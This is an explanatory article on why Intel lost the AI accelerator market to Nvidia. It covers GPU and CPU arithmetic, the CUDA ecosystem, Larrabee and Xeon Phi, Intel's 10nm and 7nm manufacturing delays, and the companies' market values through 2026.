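# Why Intel fell behind Nvidia in AI chips

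## What AI chips do, and how Nvidia took the lead

Intel, an American semiconductor company founded in 1968, makes central processing units (CPUs), which run the programs on most PCs and servers. A CPU is a general-purpose processor with a few fast cores. Nvidia, also American and founded in 1993, designs graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and were first used to draw the images in video games. Companies now train and run most artificial intelligence (AI) models on GPUs or other AI accelerators (chips built or adapted to speed up AI work). Nvidia sells by far the most AI accelerators, and Intel has sold few.

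Intel began with the stronger position. IBM put an Intel processor in its first personal computer in 1981, and Intel later supplied as much as 90% of the CPUs in data centres, according to *Intel's Fall from Grace* in Communications of the ACM. Its share of new shipments was still above 75% in 2024. Former executives, engineers, analysts and scholars disagree about why Intel missed the largest new market in its industry. Their explanations depend on what an AI chip computes and what software it needs.

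### The arithmetic of a neural network

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, which may represent the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and multiplies them by a grid of stored numbers, the model's parameters. It then adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and passes the results to the next layer. Engineers run many inputs through a layer together, so the inputs also form a grid, and the layer multiplies two grids of numbers, or matrices. Training sets the parameters by running examples through the layers, measuring the error at the end, and working backwards to find how to adjust each parameter. Inference runs the finished model. Most of the arithmetic in both training and inference is matrix multiplication.

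Multiplying two matrices of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 137 billion operations (2 × 4,096³). To get each number in the result, the chip multiplies the 4,096 numbers in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second, then adds the products, which takes about 8,192 operations. The result contains 4,096 × 4,096 numbers, or about 16.8 million. None of them depends on any other, so one calculator could compute them in turn, or 16.8 million calculators could each compute one at the same time.

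A CPU is closer to the first arrangement. Its designers build each core to finish a single sequence of instructions as fast as possible, and they devote much of the silicon to predicting which instruction comes next and keeping recent data nearby. This helps in a database or a web browser, where one step often depends on the outcome of the last. A matrix multiplication leaves almost nothing to predict. It is sped up by the vector unit, the part of a core that applies one instruction to several numbers at once. Suppose a server CPU has 32 cores running at 3 billion cycles a second, and each core has two vector units that can each multiply and add sixteen pairs of numbers per cycle. The chip can then do at most about 6 trillion operations a second, so the example takes at least 22 milliseconds.

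A GPU uses most of its silicon for arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, has 16,896 basic arithmetic units, each far simpler than a CPU core. Together they can do at most about 67 trillion operations a second on the same 32-bit numbers, which cuts the time for the example to 2 milliseconds. The H100 also has circuits that only multiply small matrices. With less precise 16-bit numbers, which work well in neural networks, these circuits cut the time to about a seventh of a millisecond. To keep the arithmetic units supplied with data, the chip's memory delivers more than 3 trillion bytes a second, roughly ten times the rate of an ordinary server CPU of the same generation. When one group of calculations has to wait for memory, the GPU switches to another group that is ready.

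These are upper limits, and real programs fall short of them. How far short depends on how carefully the code is written, so the GPU's advantage was easy to dispute in the early years. In 2010, Intel engineers responded to claims that GPUs ran a hundred times faster than CPUs. They tuned fourteen routines for both kinds of chip and found that an Nvidia GPU was, on average, only about 2.5 times as fast as an Intel desktop CPU. Intel had an interest in that result, but tuning the code carefully for both chips was a fair method. An informed engineer in 2010 could believe that better vector units in CPUs would close the gap.

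### CUDA: a way of programming, then an ecosystem

Before 2006, scientists who wanted to use a GPU for anything but graphics had to present their problem as a graphics task, with the data as an image and the formula as instructions for colouring pixels. That year Nvidia launched CUDA, a programming system that made this unnecessary. CUDA is free and includes a large set of libraries, but it works only on Nvidia GPUs.

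The first part of CUDA is its programming model. The programmer writes code for one data element, and the hardware runs it on thousands of elements at a time. In the matrix example, the code is a short function, or kernel, that identifies its row and column, adds up the products of the 4,096 pairs, and stores the sum. The program then launches 16.8 million copies, perhaps as 65,536 blocks of 256, and the GPU assigns the blocks to free processors. Since the code does not fix the number of processors, the same program runs on a cheap gaming card and on a data-centre chip, and it usually runs faster on next year's model. Work that a laboratory put into CUDA in 2008 therefore stayed useful as long as the laboratory kept buying from Nvidia.

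The simple kernel is correct but slow. Each copy fetches its own row and column from main memory, so the GPU reads the same numbers thousands of times. An expert writes the kernel so that each block loads a small tile of both matrices into fast memory on the chip and uses it as often as possible before loading the next. The best tile size differs from one GPU to another. Few programmers do this work themselves, and most call a routine from a library that Nvidia's engineers have already tuned for each generation of chip.

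The second part of CUDA includes such libraries, the AI software that relies on them, and the people who have learned to use it. This part took years to build. Nvidia supported CUDA on its gaming cards, so a student could learn it on hardware that cost a few hundred dollars. The early users were mostly scientists running demanding simulations.

The turn to AI came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the ImageNet contest, where programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million pictures. Krizhevsky wrote the CUDA code, and the training took five to six days on two Nvidia gaming cards, which were sold in ordinary shops. AlexNet's five best guesses left out the right label for 15.3% of the test pictures, compared with 26.2% for the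 runner-up. Neural networks were decades old by then, and the wide margin persuaded many researchers that earlier networks had been held back by a lack of data and computing power.

Two years later Nvidia released cuDNN, a library of tuned routines for the operations that neural networks use most, so researchers no longer needed Krizhevsky's skill with kernels. Developers built cuDNN into AI frameworks, which let researchers describe a network in a few lines of code. The first were Caffe, Theano and Torch, followed by Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch. From then on most people in the field used CUDA without writing any of it. New methods first appeared in code tested on Nvidia hardware, which gave other researchers a reason to buy the same hardware.

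In 2017 and 2018, Intel and OpenAI, then a small non-profit laboratory, discussed Intel buying a 15% stake in OpenAI for $1 billion, according to Reuters' *How Intel spurned OpenAI and fell behind the times* (2024). OpenAI was interested partly because it wanted to rely less on Nvidia's chips. Intel declined, in part because its chief executive did not expect generative AI to reach the market soon. Reuters relied on anonymous sources, though several of them had direct knowledge of the talks.

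### What it takes to leave

When a company moves language model training in PyTorch from Nvidia GPUs to another maker's accelerator, code that uses only PyTorch's standard operations needs few changes, provided the new supplier has written its own version of each operation. The company's engineers must rewrite any kernels they wrote in CUDA for speed, any direct calls to Nvidia's libraries, and often the code that passes data between chips during training. Tools can automatically translate much of the CUDA code for GPUs from AMD, which has long competed with Intel in CPUs and with Nvidia in graphics. An accelerator with a different internal design needs new kernels.

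Once the code runs on the new chip, the engineers have to retune it, because it may still be slow. They had chosen the tile sizes, number formats and way of dividing the model among chips to fit the memory and connections of Nvidia's products. They have to make those choices again, and a poor one can cancel the saving that made the new chip attractive.

Retesting takes longer than an outsider might expect. Computers round the result of each addition, so a chip that adds the same numbers in a different order reaches a slightly different total. Most of these differences are harmless, but a fault in an immature library can look like one of them for days before it ruins a training run. A careful team trains the same model on both systems for a while, compares how the errors fall, and then checks the quality of the finished model. During this time, it pays for engineers and hardware that produce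 no new product.

Much of this cost is the same whether the company buys a hundred chips or a hundred thousand, so a university group can rarely justify it, while a firm that serves one model to millions of people may recover it quickly. Google went further by designing its own AI chip, the TPU, and writing the software for it. Inference is also easier to move than training, since it needs no backward pass and usually fewer chips working together. Nvidia's advantage is therefore stronger for some customers and tasks than for others. Frameworks have spread CUDA through the field, but they also give a rival a single place to connect its own software. Communications of the ACM ranks the combination of GPU and CUDA as the hardest of Nvidia's advantages to overcome, and compares it to the position Intel and Microsoft together held in PCs. Intel and AMD have opened the source code of their own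 GPU tools, but the magazine estimates that a competitive body of software is still years away.

### The size of the gap

| Date | Intel's market value | Nvidia's market value |
|---|---|---|
| August 2000 | $509 billion | a few billion dollars |
| End of 2005 | roughly $150 billion | roughly $6 billion |
| Early December 2024 | $104 billion | $3.4 trillion |
| Autumn 2026 | about $330 billion (2 December) | close to $6 trillion (6 October) |

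Intel was briefly the most valuable public company in the world in August 2000. In 2005 its chief executive, Paul Otellini, proposed buying Nvidia for $20 billion, about ten times Nvidia's yearly revenue. The board refused because of the price and because Intel had a poor record of absorbing the companies it bought. Communications of the ACM treats this as a great missed opportunity, but that is only partly fair, because CUDA was still a year from launch and Intel's management might not have funded it through its many unprofitable early years.

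Intel's latest market value of $330 billion is an estimate based on a share price of $59.68 on 2 December, from Moadel's *Intel Is Down 58% From Its 52-Week High* (2026), and about 5.5 billion shares, a count implied by the profit figures in Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). At the year's high of $142.35 a share, the same calculation gives almost $790 billion, above the 2000 record before adjusting for inflation. MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) reported that Intel was on course to lose $140 billion of value on 30 October after a weak forecast. That is more than Intel's entire market value in December 2024.

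Nvidia's share price has moved just as sharply. The market value of nearly $6 trillion comes from Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). According to Moadel, the shares fell 26% in the month to 2 December. If they started that month near their October level, Nvidia was worth about $4.4 trillion on 2 December. The shares fell steeply again two days later.

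Revenue is the steadier measure. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year. Intel's Data Center and AI business took in $7.3 billion in the quarter that ended on 26 September, up 78%, its fastest growth in 15 years, according to Martin's *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record* (2026). Nvidia's figure is almost fifteen times Intel's. The gap in AI accelerators alone is wider, because Intel's total also includes server CPUs and custom chips. Intel credits part of its growth to AI agents, programs that need CPUs to carry out tasks in many steps. Nvidia's figure calls for some caution because its formal quarterly filing was reported likely to be late. Its shares fell on 4 December after that report, according to The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026).

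In August 2024, Reuters reported that Intel was expected to make $13.89 billion in data-centre sales that year and Nvidia $105.9 billion, about 7.6 times as much. Nvidia now earns more than that in a single quarter.

### Four explanations

Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, told customers in March 2025 that "we have been too slow to adapt and to meet your needs", as The Star's *Intel used to be the most valuable US chipmaker* reported. That concedes the failure without giving its cause. Others have been more specific. Four former executives told Reuters that Intel had believed for more than two decades that CPUs could handle AI work better, and one person recalled that its engineers found the GPU's design "ugly". Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, blamed the lack of a "cohesive product strategy". Communications of the ACM stresses Nvidia's software and Intel's insistence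 on making its own chips. These accounts can all be partly true, but they lead to different expectations about the record:

1. If loyalty to the CPU was the cause, Intel should have bent its graphics and AI projects towards x86, the instruction set of its PC and server processors, as it did with the graphics chip Larrabee, and the failures should have begun before its factories fell behind.
2. If CUDA was the cause, other makers of good hardware, AMD among them, should have struggled against Nvidia too, except with customers able to write their own software.
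3. If manufacturing was the cause, Intel's AI chips should have suffered from the delays to its 10nm and 7nm processes, and those that it had made at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, should have fared better.
4. If repeated changes of plan were the cause, Intel should have dropped chips before customers had time to adopt them, and buyers should have held back even from competitive products such as its Gaudi accelerators for fear that the next one would not run their software.

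## Larrabee: Intel's attempt to build a graphics chip from CPU cores

Most of what is publicly known about Otellini's 2005 proposal to buy Nvidia comes from two unnamed people who described the boardroom discussion to the New York Times in 2024. According to Freedman's *Intel's former CEO reportedly wanted to buy Nvidia for $20 billion*, they recalled a price of "as much as" $20 billion and said that some Intel executives already thought Nvidia's designs could matter in data centres. The board refused and instead backed an internal graphics project called Larrabee, as TrendForce's *Intel's Unfulfilled USD 20 Billion Proposal to NVIDIA* (2024) also recounts. Pat Gelsinger, a senior Intel engineer who left in 2009 and returned as chief executive from 2021 to 2024, led the project.

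Intel had good reasons to want a GPU. PC makers were spending a growing share of their chip budgets on graphics and a shrinking share on CPUs, according to Peddie's *Intel's Fourth Graphics Attempt* (2022). People had also begun to use GPUs for work other than graphics, and Gelsinger believed that "if workloads emerged that weren't on the Intel architecture, Intel lost" (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of Pat Gelsinger, part 2*, 2019). He mentioned CUDA, which came out a year after Larrabee began, so this was probably more a reason to continue the project than to start it.

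Intel chose to build Larrabee from x86 cores. Halfhill explained in the trade journal Microprocessor Report in 2008 that Intel hoped to attract scientific programmers by letting them use their existing tools and source code. A PC could also share work more easily between a CPU and a GPU with the same architecture. Gelsinger had gone further in 2007, telling The Register, "We don't think there is any such thing as a general purpose GPU." According to TechRadar's *Where it all went wrong for Intel's Larrabee*, Intel assumed that the two kinds of chip were converging, since CPUs were gaining cores and GPUs were becoming easier to program. If that was right, Intel already had the most popular CPU and did not need to copy Nvidia.

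Michael Cusumano, a management scholar at MIT, gives a more general explanation in his column for Communications of the ACM. He writes that Andy Grove, Intel's chief executive from 1987 to 1998, gave away technology that helped other firms write PC software, because more software meant more sales of x86 chips. By the mid-1990s there were about five million applications for PCs running Windows on x86. Cusumano argues that a company in that position finds it very hard to move beyond its old advantage while profits are high and the market seems to change slowly, even though that is when it is best able to.

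Larrabee fits only part of this argument. Intel started the project in 2005, before CUDA existed and seven years before AlexNet, so it was not late. But it did try to enter the new market with the product that dominated the old one. It had made a similar choice in phones, where it gave up making chips based on the rival Arm design in favour of x86. David Yoffie, a former Intel director who has written with Cusumano, called that choice "a major strategic error" in Fortune (2025). The four former executives who told Reuters that Intel thought CPUs could handle AI better were describing the same preference. Despite that preference, Intel made an early and expensive effort to compete with GPUs through Larrabee.

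### A chip full of small Pentiums

*Larrabee* (Seiler, Carmean and colleagues, 2008), a paper presented at a graphics conference, describes the design. Intel started with the core of the Pentium, a processor from the early 1990s. That core runs instructions in the order they arrive, so it needs little of the circuitry that a modern CPU uses to find later instructions it can run early. Intel added a vector unit to each core that handled 16 numbers at once. The unit took up about a third of the core and did most of the core's arithmetic.

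To show the advantage of using many simple cores, Larrabee's designers compared a desktop CPU with two modern cores to a test design with ten simple ones, which took up roughly the same area and used the same power. A simple core could do at most half as much per cycle on a single sequence of instructions, but the ten together could carry out 160 vector operations per cycle, against eight for the desktop chip. Each of the 160 could also combine a multiplication and an addition, which the older vector units could not do, so the advantage in arithmetic was 40 to 1. The design addressed the weakness of CPUs in parallel work while keeping the x86 instruction set.

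The riskier decision was to draw graphics mostly in software. A game describes a scene as triangles, and the chip has to work out which pixels each triangle covers, a step called rasterisation. GPUs have dedicated circuits for it, while Larrabee ran it as an ordinary program on its cores. Seiler and colleagues conceded that dedicated circuits are "unquestionably more efficient" at full speed, but argued for software because the share of processing time spent on rasterisation varies between games. It was 3.2% in two of the games they studied but 20.1% in a third, *F.E.A.R.*, so a fixed circuit would often be either idle or overloaded. Larrabee did have dedicated circuits for texture filtering, which blends the images laid over surfaces, because software took 12 to 40 times as long.

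Intel estimated that 25 cores running at 1 GHz would be enough to draw *F.E.A.R.* or *Gears of War* at 60 frames a second on a large screen of the time. The estimate was based on simulating a single core and assuming that speed would rise in proportion to the number of cores. That assumption held fairly well in a separate simulation, falling 7% to 10% short of proportional speed at 48 cores. But the estimate didn't cover when Intel would have a working chip, or how fast Nvidia's would be by then.

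### The trouble with the vector unit

Code that handled one number at a time got at most a sixteenth of Larrabee's peak speed. Code that used the vector unit for most of its work also fell well short of the peak. Suppose a program takes 100 seconds without vector instructions, and a programmer converts 90% of the work. Those 90 seconds shrink to 5.6 and the other 10 don't change, so the program takes 15.6 seconds and runs 6.4 times faster. To get half of the possible 16-fold speedup, the programmer has to convert more than 93% of the work.

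Intel expected its compiler, the program that turns source code into instructions for the chip, to do most of this conversion. The compiler's automatic vectoriser looks for loops that repeat the same steps on many numbers and tries to run 16 repetitions together. This is safe only if no repetition needs the result of an earlier one. If the compiler cannot confirm that, perhaps because the loop calls a function whose code is not available to it, it leaves the loop unchanged. The program still gives the right answer but runs at a fraction of the speed.

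Matt Pharr, a graphics programmer at Intel during the project, later wrote that a Larrabee hardware architect repeatedly told developers they could get several trillion operations a second just by recompiling ordinary C. Seiler and colleagues had promised only that many programs would "execute correctly" once recompiled. Pharr and other graphics programmers sent Intel's compiler team examples that the vectoriser could not handle. Some months later the team would announce a fix, and the programmers would soon find more failures. A small change to the source code could stop the compiler from producing vector instructions, and a new version of the compiler could change which loops it vectorised. Anyone who cared about speed had to learn what code that particular compiler could vectorise. A few experts were happy to write the vector instructions by hand, but Pharr thought only about five people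 in the world could program the chip that way.

The graphics programmers wanted something closer to CUDA, where the copies of a kernel are parallel from the start, so the compiler does not have to prove that they can run in parallel. Pharr recalls that one of the compiler team's lead architects kept asking what happened when the CUDA compiler failed to vectorise. The question made no sense because CUDA does not vectorise, but the architect did not understand this even after repeated explanations.

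Pharr wrote from memory and was a party to the dispute. He later wrote ispc, a compiler that brought this way of programming to the vector units of ordinary CPUs. This makes his account more interesting as evidence about Intel's loyalty to the CPU, because it shows that the x86 instruction set did not prevent a CUDA-like language. Intel had people who knew how to build one, but the compiler team saw no need for it. Pharr blames Larrabee's failure on late hardware, a late software rasteriser and buyers' growing concern about power consumption, rather than on the compiler. Larrabee did worse on power consumption than a conventional GPU.

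The vectoriser mattered less for AI because multiplying large matrices is the kind of regular loop that Intel's compiler team handled best, and an expert can write it once for everyone else to use. Its limits would have made work harder for researchers trying out operations that no library yet contained.

### Two cancellations

In November 2009 Justin Rattner, Intel's chief technology officer, showed a Larrabee chip reaching a trillion operations a second. According to Peddie, the test multiplied two matrices of about 4,000 rows and columns, and Intel had raised the clock speed slightly to reach that speed. At that rate, the multiplication takes about 0.14 seconds. Nvidia's fastest single-chip card at the time had a theoretical peak of about a trillion operations a second, so Larrabee was competitive at matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks.

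Intel (2008) announced that the first Larrabee product would target the PC graphics market in 2009 or 2010, although a member of the Larrabee team, quoted in The Chip Letter's *Intel's Larabee Legacy*, has argued that it "was never primarily a graphics card". In early December 2009, within weeks of Rattner's demonstration, Intel dropped the planned card. *Intel Bails on Larrabee Graphics Chip* (Bansal, 2009) reported a spokesman's explanation that both the silicon and the software were behind schedule and that the delays would make the card uncompetitive. The chip would go to software developers instead. *Intel Kills Larrabee GPU* (Smith, 2010) reported that on 25 May 2010 Intel announced it would bring no separate graphics product to market, "at least in the short-term", and would use the design for scientific computing.

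The chip worked, and its software provided the features of DirectX 11, then Microsoft's newest graphics standard, and ran hundreds of games, according to PC Perspective's *Intel Larrabee Post Mortem by Tom Forsyth* (2016), a summary of an account by one of the chip's engineers. But it was too slow for the power and effort it required. In a talk at Stanford in January 2010, Forsyth described a design target of 2 bytes from memory per core per cycle. With 32 cores at 1.5 GHz, that is 96 billion bytes a second, about what observers expected of Nvidia's next chip. Greg Pfister, a specialist in parallel computing, discussed the talk in Perils of Parallel's *The Problem with Larrabee* (2010). He first judged the target impossible because he counted 2 bytes for each of a core's four threads, but he accepted a reader's correction. Even at 2 bytes per core, a core had to do 64 operations for every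 32-bit number it fetched to stay fully busy. Large matrix multiplications can do this by reusing numbers held on the chip, but much other code cannot.

Pfister also worried about the cost of the software. Forsyth had talked about tuning a new version of the graphics program for a popular game and shipping it six months after the game came out. Nvidia also tunes its software for individual games, but its chips had dedicated circuits for much of the work that Larrabee did in software, which Intel's programmers had to keep rewriting.

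In September 2010 Thomas Piazza, who ran Intel's graphics architecture group, told a conference panel that doing every function in software was "impractical". The attempt had run into a "performance per watt issue", he said, according to TechRadar's *Intel*, and "naturally a rasterizer wants to be fixed function." Piazza was blaming software graphics rather than x86, while Smith thought that x86 itself imposed a "tax" on the chip. The two faults are hard to separate, because Intel had chosen software graphics in order to build the chip from CPU cores.

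Manufacturing is a poor explanation for this failure. Intel made the first Larrabee chips on its 45nm process, when its factories were among the best in the world and its problems with 10nm were still years away.

### Xeon Phi

Intel dropped the graphics product but kept the chip design for scientific computing. It gave the first version to developers under the name Knights Ferry and sold the second, Knights Corner, as Xeon Phi from late 2012. According to Peddie, Forsyth recalled that the graphics and scientific cards carried "the exact same chip", and that the only physical difference was that the scientific cards had no monitor socket. Xeon Phi had some success in that market. The Chinese supercomputer Tianhe-2, which used 48,000 of the cards, was the fastest in the world from 2013 to 2016.

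Knights Corner arrived within weeks of AlexNet's victory but never became a common tool for AI research, partly because it was less accessible than a gaming card. An early Xeon Phi model cost $2,649, about five times the launch price of the gaming cards on which Krizhevsky trained AlexNet, and few students had a reason to own one. When Intel cancelled its graphics card, it gave up a cheap, mass-market product on which programmers might have learned its system. Knights Corner was also less compatible with x86 software than its marketing suggested. Programmers had to recompile existing software to run it at all, then rework it for the vector units to make it fast, so moving to CUDA was not obviously harder.

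In 2016 Intel released a stronger product, the second generation of Xeon Phi, called Knights Landing, which could run ordinary x86 programs and serve as a computer's main processor. Intel claimed that four servers using it trained AlexNet 2.3 times as fast as a system with four Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia replied that Intel's GPU results came from an 18-month-old version of the Caffe framework. Nvidia found that with current software the same four GPUs were 30% faster than the four Xeon Phi servers, and four of its newer cards were 90% faster. Both companies had an interest in the outcome, but the updated software was public and anyone with the hardware could repeat the test. Nvidia's existing customers also benefited from the new software, which had turned a large deficit into a lead on the same chips.

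The hardware was behind as well. Knights Landing could do about 6 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. Nvidia's P100, from the same year, could do more than 10 trillion, and twice as many on 16-bit numbers, on a slightly smaller chip. Intel made Knights Landing on its 14nm process and TSMC made the P100 on a comparable one, so a manufacturing delay cannot explain the difference. In late 2017 Intel released a version of Xeon Phi adapted for deep learning that could do up to nearly 14 trillion operations a second. By then Nvidia was selling the V100, whose circuits for multiplying small matrices could reach about 120 trillion at lower precision. Intel cancelled a planned 10nm successor and began to withdraw the whole line in 2018.

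### "A fourth the size"

Gelsinger left Intel for the storage company EMC in September 2009, three months before the first cancellation. In the oral history, recorded in March 2019, he argued that if Intel had "stayed with it", Nvidia "would be a fourth the size they are today". Nvidia was then worth about $100 billion, so he was in effect claiming that Larrabee would have reduced its value by about $75 billion. In the year to January 2019, Nvidia had revenue of $11.7 billion, of which $2.9 billion came from data centres and more than half from gaming. If Intel had taken all of the data-centre business, Nvidia would still have had three-quarters of its revenue. For Nvidia to shrink to a quarter of its size, Larrabee would have had to win most of the gaming market too, where it had already failed, or investors would have had to lose nearly all their hopes for Nvidia's future in AI.

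In the same 2019 interview, Gelsinger conceded that "the graphics program was struggling" and would have needed several generations of chips and strong support from Intel's leaders. Intel had intended it for graphics and scientific computing and was not yet considering AI. Gelsinger recalled thinking when he left in 2009 that the job needed two or three more years, but in hindsight he said "it was ten years of work to go make that happen."

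Xeon Phi is the closest thing to a test of what would have happened if Intel had continued with Larrabee. Intel kept developing Larrabee's cores and vector units for most of those ten years, with good factories and customers in scientific computing, and still lost to Nvidia in AI. Gelsinger could fairly answer that Xeon Phi was a half-hearted version of the plan, without the graphics card or a leader who believed in it. If so, Intel was missing a cheap card and lasting investment in software, which were Nvidia's strengths, and little of the original case for x86 would remain.

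Bryan Cantrill, a co-founder of the server company Oxide, strongly disagreed with Gelsinger's claim. In *Why Gelsinger was wrong for Intel*, he argued that Nvidia already had a clear lead by 2009, while Intel had a poor record in software and no pattern of lasting success outside x86. He called Larrabee "an unusable disaster", though that is hard to reconcile with the games it ran. Cantrill had his own grievance, since Intel had cancelled a networking chip on which Oxide had built its product. But he agreed with Gelsinger that Intel was wrong to abandon its work on graphics. He counts this among the company's biggest mistakes of the past two decades, because Intel threw away a flawed first attempt when it could have learned from it and tried again.

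In late 2023, as chief executive, Gelsinger told an audience at MIT that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had worked hard at graphics and then "got extraordinarily lucky", according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel CEO says Nvidia's AI dominance is pure luck*. He also said that Intel "basically did nothing in the space for 15 years", which leaves out Xeon Phi. He said he had been "pushed out" of Intel in 2009, but four years before the MIT talk he had described choosing between an offer from EMC and one from Intel to stay.

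Bryan Catanzaro, a vice-president at Nvidia, answered that Nvidia's dominance "came from vision and execution. Which Intel lacked." He had worked on applications for Larrabee at Intel in 2007 and joined Nvidia the next year to work on machine learning. According to TweakTown's *Intel CEO on NVIDIA AI GPU dominance*, he wrote that many of his colleagues at Intel had seen both the opportunity and the danger, but that managers expected to crush a company with a tenth of Intel's revenue. Catanzaro has a reason to favor Nvidia because he works there, but he is one of the few people who saw both companies from the inside at the time.

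Nvidia was partly lucky. PC Gamer's *Intel CEO laments Nvidia's 'extraordinarily lucky' AI dominance* pointed out that a CUDA document from 2007 listed physics simulation, finance and biology among the uses for Nvidia's chips but did not mention AI. After leaving Intel a second time, Gelsinger praised Huang's "tenacity" in refusing to build a CPU when the CPU was "the king of the hill", according to HotHardware's *Ex-Intel CEO Gelsinger*. When AlexNet appeared, Nvidia had been selling gaming cards that ran CUDA for almost six years, and Intel had yet to ship its first Xeon Phi.

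## The delays to Intel's 10nm and 7nm manufacturing

In 2012, the year of AlexNet, Intel had the most advanced chip factories in the world. It was making CPUs on its 22nm process, while TSMC had used an older 40nm process for the chips in the two gaming cards that trained AlexNet. Each new process fits more transistors, the switches that make up a chip, into the same area, so a chip can do more work for the same cost and power. Intel had introduced a new process about every two years since 1999, though the step to 14nm took three. It planned to ship its first 10nm chips in the second half of 2016, but delayed volume production to 2017, then to 2018, and finally to 2019 (Shilov, 2018, *Intel Delays Mass Production of 10 nm CPUs to 2019*).

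### Multiple patterning and EUV

A factory builds a chip in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with a light-sensitive material, shines light through a patterned plate, and uses the pattern left in the coating to etch the layer beneath. Intel's machines used ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193nm. In a single exposure, they could print parallel lines no closer than about 80nm, measured centre to centre.

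Engineers make finer lines with multiple patterning. In one common method, they print lines 80nm apart, deposit a thin film on both sides of each line, and remove the line. This leaves two strips of film for every original line, so the spacing falls to 40nm. Repeating this reduces the spacing to 20nm, and engineers call the two-round process quad patterning.

At 14nm, Intel's closest metal wires were 52nm apart. For 10nm it chose 36nm, according to slides by Mistry (2017), an Intel manufacturing executive. That was slightly too close for double patterning, so Intel used quad patterning on three critical layers, according to WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2017 + ISSCC 2018*. Brian Krzanich, then chief executive, said Intel had to expose the wafer up to six times to draw certain features. Every extra step takes time, has to line up with the earlier ones to within a few nanometres, and can leave defects.

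Intel was also trying to change a lot at once. A new process traditionally doubled transistor density, but Intel aimed for 2.7 times the density of 14nm. It introduced cobalt into some of the wiring and moved electrical contacts on top of the transistors' active parts to save space. *Intel Details Manufacturing through 2023* (Cutress and Shilov, 2019) reports that Intel's executives conceded in 2019 that the plan, which dated from 2013, had been too complex and that they had not given the teams clear goals. Intel did reach its target density. *Intel 10nm Logic Process Analysis* (TechInsights, 2018) reports that an early 10nm chip from a Lenovo laptop had 100.8 million transistors per square millimetre, exactly the figure Intel had promised. But too few of the chips worked for Intel to sell them in volume at a reasonable cost.

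Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography uses light with a wavelength of 13.5nm, a fourteenth of the older wavelength, so one exposure can replace several. The light is difficult to produce and control. An EUV machine makes it by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, then steers it with mirrors in a vacuum, because air and glass absorb it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines. Intel committed $4.1 billion to ASML in 2012, partly for EUV research, but did not expect the technology to be ready in time for 10nm.

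According to Communications of the ACM, Intel's executives and engineers greatly overestimated how far they could go without EUV, which TSMC adopted in 2019. This explains only part of the delay, because TSMC began volume production of its first 7nm process without EUV in 2018. TOP500 noted that rival companies' 7nm processes had about the same density as Intel's 10nm. TSMC kept its closest wires 40nm apart, which was still possible with double patterning. It also reached roughly the density of Intel's 10nm in two steps, while Intel tried to do it in one. TSMC had first gained experience with its own 10nm process, which Intel estimated had about half the density of Intel's 10nm, according to *Intel Unveils 10, 22nm Processes* (Merritt, 2017).

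### The 7nm delay

Intel planned its 7nm process more cautiously than its 10nm process. It aimed only to double the transistor density, reduced the number of rules that chip designers had to follow, and used extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for some layers. In May 2019 it promised that its first 7nm product, a data-centre GPU, would arrive in 2021.

On 23 July 2020, Intel (2020) announced that its 7nm CPUs would arrive about six months later than planned because the process's yield was about twelve months behind target. *Intel shares dive on continued manufacturing woes* reported that Bob Swan, then chief executive, said engineers had found a "defect mode" that lowered the yield. According to SiliconANGLE (2020), the first 7nm PC chip was now due in late 2022 or early 2023. Intel missed that date too and shipped the chip in December 2023, after renaming the process Intel 4. The 7nm process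 used EUV lithography and was still late, so Intel's manufacturing problems went beyond its choice of lithography.

| Intel process | Planned volume production | Actual volume production | Comparable TSMC process |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10nm | Second half of 2016 | 2019 for laptop CPUs, 2021 for mainstream server CPUs | 7nm: 2018, and 2019 for a version with EUV |
| 7nm (Intel 4) | 2021 | Late 2023 | 5nm, with EUV: 2020 |

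### Why low yield hurts large chips most

Suppose that defects fall at random across a wafer and that a single defect ruins the chip it lands on. The share of chips that work is then

yield = e^(−defect density × area)

where e is about 2.718. The following numbers are illustrative and are not Intel's own. At 0.5 defects per square centimetre, about 61% of 1 cm² chips work but only 2% of 8 cm² chips. At 0.1 defects, the figures are 90% and 45%. Mature processes usually have between 0.1 and 0.2, according to TechSpot, so the higher figure represents a process in trouble.

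A standard wafer has an area of about 707 cm², enough for 88 of the large chips, ignoring waste at the edges. About 40 of them work at the lower defect density, and only one or two at the higher. Because the factory spends about the same on the wafer either way, the higher density raises the cost of each working small chip by half and that of each working large chip almost 25-fold. Nvidia's H100 is slightly larger than 8 cm². Makers of laptop chips can tolerate a poor process for a while, unlike makers of large AI chips. Consistent with this, Intel released small 10nm laptop chips about two years before its mainstream 10nm server CPUs.

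Designers can reduce the damage from defects by including spare circuits. The H100's full design has 144 groups of arithmetic units, but Nvidia sells the chip with 132 switched on, so a defect in one group doesn't have to ruin the chip. They can also divide a large chip into small tiles, test each one, and join only those that work. At the higher defect density, dividing an 8 cm² chip into eight 1 cm² tiles raises the usable share of the silicon from 2% to 61%, though some chips will fail when the factory joins the tiles.

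### Knights Hill, Ponte Vecchio and Aurora

In 2015 the US Department of Energy ordered a supercomputer called Aurora from Intel for Argonne National Laboratory. Intel was to deliver it in 2018 with more than 50,000 Knights Hill processors, the 10nm generation of Xeon Phi. In 2017 Intel cancelled Knights Hill, saying it would replace the chip with a new design for a faster machine. Intel did not publicly blame 10nm, but it could barely make small chips on that process in 2018, so it could not have made so many large ones.

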